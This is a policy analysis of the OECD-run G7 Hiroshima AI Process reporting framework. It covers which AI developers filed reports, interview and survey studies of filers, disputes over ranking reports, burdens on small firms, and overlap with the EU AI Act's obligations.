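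With the new tick-boxes, the OECD can report more exact findings. Its blog post *Governing agentic AI* (1 December 2026) reports that 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy AI agents. Twenty of those 26 described specific practices for identifying the risks agents bring, and 16 explained how they deal with agents when managing risk over a system's lifecycle. Only eight described assessing the whole system, including the tools an agent can use, the data and memory it can reach and the other software it connects to. One of the eight was a business with fewer than ten employees.

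These figures are more informative than "many", but they give every organisation equal weight. The OECD notes that the reported activity ranges from a few internal research agents to agent features across thousands of product releases. Six organisations use agents but reported no specific way of identifying the risks. They may have no such method, or may have left it out of their reports.

### Which developers are missing

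| Developer | 2025 | 2026, to 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI | Filed | Filed |
| Google | Filed | Apparently filed |
| Amazon | Filed in October | Pledged, no report |
| Cohere (Canada) | No report | Filed |
| Mistral AI (France) | No report | Pledged, no report |
| Meta, xAI (United States) | No report | No report |

Meta and xAI are the most important companies missing. Neither filed a report in either year or was on the pledge list in May 2026. Mistral is also absent, which is awkward for France, which hosted the launch of version 2.0 during its presidency. No Chinese developer has filed, and the eligibility rules would probably bar one from doing so.

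The framework provides no information about whether companies that did not file reports apply the Code. They may publish the same material elsewhere, so their absence is not evidence that they neglect safety. But because they are missing, the G7 cannot use the reports to describe how advanced AI developers behave as a group.

### What a company's own account can establish

A company report has some value as evidence of what an organisation was willing to state publicly on a given date. Microsoft has now said publicly that it would pause work on a model whose risks it could not sufficiently reduce, and a journalist or regulator who learned of a contrary case could quote that promise. A report is most useful in this way when the answer is in the report itself and the company cannot quietly revise it.

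Microsoft conceded that scientifically valid ways of evaluating generative AI are "nascent" and that many widely used benchmarks translate poorly to real-world settings. This admission probably deserves more weight than the pages of description around it, because a company gains little by inventing a weakness. It is also a reason for caution about every filer's test results.

A report cannot establish whether a practice works, or whether staff follow it when a release is running late. Companies may also report practices that the Code did not prompt. Microsoft's report prominently features the specialist red team that tests its highest-risk systems, but the company set up that team in 2018, five years before the G7 wrote the Code.

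## Interviews and surveys: what reporting changes and where it falls short

Company reports contain little about why organisations filed or what the work changed inside them. Two research teams, one in Japan and one in Washington, asked people directly and also collected complaints. The OECD has since revised the questionnaire, so readers can check which complaints it acted on.

### The two studies

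Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi interviewed staff at 11 of the first 19 filers for *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (2025), a University of Tokyo working paper. They held the interviews online in April and May 2025, spent 30 to 45 minutes with each company, and usually spoke to the people who had drafted its answers. Interviewees spoke anonymously and for themselves, not for their employers.

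Seven of the 11 companies were Japanese and four were American: Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. The team wrote to the other eight filers through their contact forms but got no interviews. These eight included Anthropic and every filer based outside Japan and the United States. They also included every filer with fewer than 250 employees, going by the sizes that Bogen and colleagues list, so the study covers only large companies.

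On 3 June 2025 the team presented its findings at a meeting in Tokyo to most of the interviewees, as well as government officials and academics. Yoichi Iida, a Japanese official who had been a driving force behind HAIP, opened the meeting, so companies were criticising the framework in front of him, although the meeting's rules barred anyone from attributing remarks afterwards.

The Washington study, by Brookings and the Center for Democracy and Technology, covered a wider range of people. Bogen and colleagues received 110 responses to a survey of mostly open-ended questions. They also interviewed people who had helped design the framework, civil society representatives, and staff at major developers and deployers. They sought out people who knew little about HAIP and organisations that knew it well but had not filed a report.

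Respondents were recruited through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels. People who don't follow AI policy online probably never saw the invitation. Among respondents who gave an affiliation, researchers were the largest group. Because this was a convenience sample, made up of whoever was easy to reach, its percentages do not describe any wider population.

Brookings disclosed that its general donors include Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which have all filed reports, and said that donations do not influence its findings. One co-author, Joshua Meltzer, had moved to Amazon Web Services by the time the study came out. The study is fairly critical of large developers, which is some reassurance, but none of its recommendations would penalise a company for reporting badly.

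### Why companies filed, and what they say changed

The Tokyo interviewees had five audiences in mind. Some companies wanted to show international bodies such as the OECD that they followed emerging norms. Others wrote for their own governments, hoping to influence new rules or show that they were ready for them. Companies that sell to other businesses wanted to help customers vet them as suppliers. A fourth group wrote for the public, including shareholders and students looking for jobs, and many companies also wrote for their own employees.

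Many interviewees said that preparing the report was useful in itself, because it made departments coordinate and agree on who was responsible for what. Some companies mainly rearranged material they had already published, while others had to gather new information. Several Japanese companies found it hard to explain the exercise to the departments involved. On *Reporting Framework*, a page promoting the scheme, Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications cites such internal benefits as evidence of the scheme's value.

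The claim is plausible, since a company can hardly describe who approves a release without first finding out. But most of the interviewees had written the reports themselves and had reason to think the work worthwhile. Better coordination is also a modest effect. Ema and colleagues give no example of a company that added a safety test or delayed a release because of the questionnaire. Bogen and colleagues asked filers whether completing the questionnaire had encouraged changes to their internal policies, offering "yes", "maybe" and "no" as answers, but did not publish a tally.

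### The quarrel over ranking

At the June meeting, the Tokyo researchers showed participants a set of criteria for judging the reports and a sample ranking. Some participants objected strongly. Ema and colleagues took the objection seriously and warned that simplistic scores could discourage companies from filing. They also cited Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being useful once people aim for it. A company that expects a score will write its report to earn a good one. They would prefer to treat a report as "credit for transparency efforts", and want any evaluation to allow for differences between industries and cultures.

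The objectors had an interest in the outcome, because they were the ones who would be ranked. Bogen and colleagues argue that if outsiders cannot tell a strong report from a weak one, a company with good practices gains little reputation by filing, and companies with gaps have every reason to keep reports hard to compare. Both arguments seem partly right, because scores could drive away weaker filers, but without scores stronger filers have little reason to make an effort.

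The European Union wanted early on to name companies that fell short, but so far the objectors have prevailed. The European Commission's *Why your organisation should learn about HAIP*, an unsigned and undated post on one of its community websites, now presents the absence of ranking, scoring and shaming as one of the scheme's attractions.

### Answers that are hard to compare

Interviewees in Tokyo did not know whether to describe particular models or company-wide policies, or whether to write as developers or as users of AI. After reading each other's reports, some suggested a page limit. They also noticed that words such as "safety" and "quality" meant different things in different reports. Yet some valued the vagueness, because the OECD's broad definition of "advanced AI systems" let companies working with small language models or AI agents take part too.

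Version 2.0 partly meets this objection. Filers now tick boxes and state their role, and the OECD defines some terms, including red teaming and AI agents. An optional field for the organisation's size would help readers compare similar organisations if filers completed it.

The remaining weakness is that the OECD seldom asks how widely a practice applies. In Question 15 of its questionnaire, for example, filers tick the kinds of information they publish "for any of your AI products". A company with 200 products could tick the box for red-teaming results after publishing them for one, so two filers who tick the same box may have done very different amounts of work.

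### Claims that nobody checks

Bogen and colleagues recommended that filers disclose whether an outsider had audited any part of a report and, if so, who did it, when, and what the auditor found, so that readers could tell which passages had been checked. They did not ask the OECD to audit reports itself. Ema and colleagues agreed that accuracy matters but thought external audits might work better under a separate scheme.

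The OECD has not adopted the recommendation. Filers can tick a box for independent third-party red teaming, and the form then has a question about whether a national AI safety institute took part. These answers give useful information about a company's systems, but version 2.0 has no field for an audit of the report itself. Under its rules, the Secretariat still does not verify the substance of reports, so a false claim of outside testing would be accepted.

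The revision did better on some details that the Washington team wanted. Version 2.0 covers who has the authority to decide in high-risk cases and whether the board oversees AI risk, both of which the team had suggested asking about. The OECD left out a third suggested question, whether safety teams are independent of product teams and commercial pressure, which is probably the most uncomfortable of the three for a company to answer.

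### The burden on small firms

A small company may lack the staff to complete a long questionnaire. It may also lack the information, because a firm that builds an application on another company's model often knows little about how that model was trained or tested. Bogen and colleagues suggested a separate, lighter framework for such organisations, so that the OECD would not have to lower expectations for everyone.

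The OECD kept a single questionnaire and tried to make it easier to complete. In several security questions, an organization can now tick a box to say it has delegated the responsibility by contract to a model or infrastructure provider. Many small firms can truthfully give this answer, and it is a good fix for the problem of missing information. It is less clear that the staffing problem is solved, since a small application developer still has to answer almost every question.

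On a page from the pilot of version 2.0, the OECD estimated that the form takes three to four hours, depending on how available the information is and how much internal coordination is needed. The Tokyo interviews suggest that coordination takes much of the effort, at least in large companies. A firm of eight people has fewer departments to consult, so it might finish in an afternoon. Neither study shows whether this is so, because the Tokyo team interviewed no small filers and the Washington team published no figures on time spent. Version 2.0 includes an optional question about the staff time and annual cost of compliance work, which could eventually provide such figures.

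### Reports without a clear reader

Procurement officers, regulators and students want different things from a report, and version 1 gave companies no guidance on whom to write for. Both teams proposed much the same easy remedy, that each organisation state its intended audience, but version 2.0 has no field for this.

Few people may be reading the reports. About half of the respondents to the Washington survey had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail. The true level of awareness is probably lower, because the researchers recruited through channels that people interested in AI policy already use. Interviewees in Tokyo also said that the scheme's significance was poorly understood, even inside their own companies. One thought that interest from shareholders and institutional investors would be a strong incentive to take part. Ema and colleagues proposed sessions for investors,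 wider use of the HAIP logo and an annual summit in Hiroshima. Because a new questionnaire cannot raise awareness, that job falls to the OECD and governments.

### Those who stayed away and those who could not file

The task force behind the questionnaire included two Italian companies, the AI developer iGenius and the defence and aerospace group Leonardo, according to the list that Ema and colleagues reproduce from the OECD. Fewer than half of the task force's 17 members filed a report in the first round, and neither Italian company has filed one. Both knew the framework from their work on the task force, so the absence of any Italian report is harder to attribute to ignorance.

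Some of the other absences matter less. The task force included LNE, a French testing laboratory, and SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses how developers manage risk, and nobody would expect either to report like a model developer. Meta, Databricks and Mistral AI do develop models, so their absence matters more. OpenText, a software company also on the task force, was on the pledge list that the OECD (2026) published with version 2.0.

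Simpler questions do not give a reluctant company a reason to answer them. Bogen and colleagues suggested that governments in the Friends Group, and large companies that buy AI, should count a good report in a supplier's favour when they award contracts or funding. That would be a real incentive, but it would require the buyer to judge which reports are good, which brings back the dispute over ranking.

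Organisations that could not file complained instead about the eligibility rules. The Washington team counted 13 Friends Group countries whose organisations the rules excluded, including Indonesia, Kenya, Malaysia, Nigeria, Thailand, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. Three of the 13, Bulgaria, Croatia and Cyprus, were doubtful cases because the European Union's adherence to the OECD's recommendation on AI may cover them.

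The OECD's rules on home jurisdictions had not changed by January 2026. Version 2.0 opened the framework to more kinds of organisation, but the OECD announced no change for the 13 excluded countries at the launch, and none of the reports filed by the end of November came from them. The exclusion is awkward for the Friends Group because its 2026 plan has Thailand helping to lead workshops on subjects that include the framework. A government can remove the obstacle by adhering to the recommendation, but companies have to wait for it to do so.

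### Duplication and EU law

Companies that offer AI models in Europe already have to document them under the EU's AI Act, so another questionnaire can look like duplicate work. The Act's duties for providers of general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August 2025, and an EU code of practice sets out how to meet them. Signing the code is voluntary, but ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes it as the default way to demonstrate compliance with the Act's binding duties.

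*From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) divides the EU code into two tiers. All providers of general-purpose models face baseline requirements on transparency and copyright. Providers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, also face requirements on safety and security.

The EU code requires companies to do things that the OECD only asks them to describe. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), Commitment 8 requires a provider to assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. The provider must also give those responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. In version 2.0, the OECD asks which bodies handle AI risk and who is ultimately accountable. A company's report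 would be complete even if the company answered that one executive handles everything without a budget.

The AI Act also obliges providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the authorities, whereas the OECD asks whether an organisation has any mechanism for receiving or sharing incident reports and accepts "No" as an answer. The Act's duty has gaps, though. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face was reportable but that future ones may not be. To enforce the Act, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model and fine its provider, while the OECD can penalise an organisation by removing it from a web page.

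The OECD argues that the two regimes fit together. The OECD (2026) says that it aligned the framework with several risk management systems to promote consistency, and version 2.0 lists the EU code among the standards a filer can tick. *Bridging frameworks*, a September 2026 OECD blog post by Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie and Jonathan Salter, makes the argument in more detail. It draws on a mapping by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, which found that 80 percent of the questions in version 2.0 refer to requirements covered by the EU regime, so a company can reuse evidence it prepared for EU compliance. But only 58 percent of those overlapping questions, or a little under half of the whole questionnaire, had strong or partial alignment.

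The overlap makes filing less work for a company that already complies with EU law, but the company's report also adds less. It mainly adds public disclosure, since much of the EU paperwork goes to regulators or business customers, while the OECD publishes every report in full. The framework adds more where no comparable law exists, and for organisations that only use AI and so fall outside the rules for model providers.

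Companies have their own reasons to like a common questionnaire. In the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, a July 2026 blog post, the Salesforce executive Paula Goldman calls regulatory fragmentation "the real threat" and argues for a shared framework and language. Some of the Tokyo interviewees similarly hoped that links between the framework and national laws would reduce their reporting work. Salesforce has a stake in this because it sells AI agents, contributed to both versions of the questionnaire and gains if governments accept one set of answers. Its complaint about conflicting definitions is still reasonable and supports common definitions, but it gives no reason to keep them voluntary.

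### From reporting to safer systems

Bogen and colleagues want the OECD to set out a theory of change, an account of how publishing reports is supposed to improve conduct. In their version, companies first examine themselves, then compare their practices with those of others, gradually improve their processes and move towards shared standards. The Tokyo interviews support the first step for large companies, based on what those companies said about themselves, but there is little evidence for the later steps.

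The Washington team also suggested asking companies how their governance had changed over time and whether the framework had prompted the change. The OECD did not add that question to version 2.0, and the answers would have covered only procedures. Researchers would need test results or incident records from before and after companies began to report, and similar data from developers that never filed, to find out whether AI systems had become safer, but neither team collected any such data.
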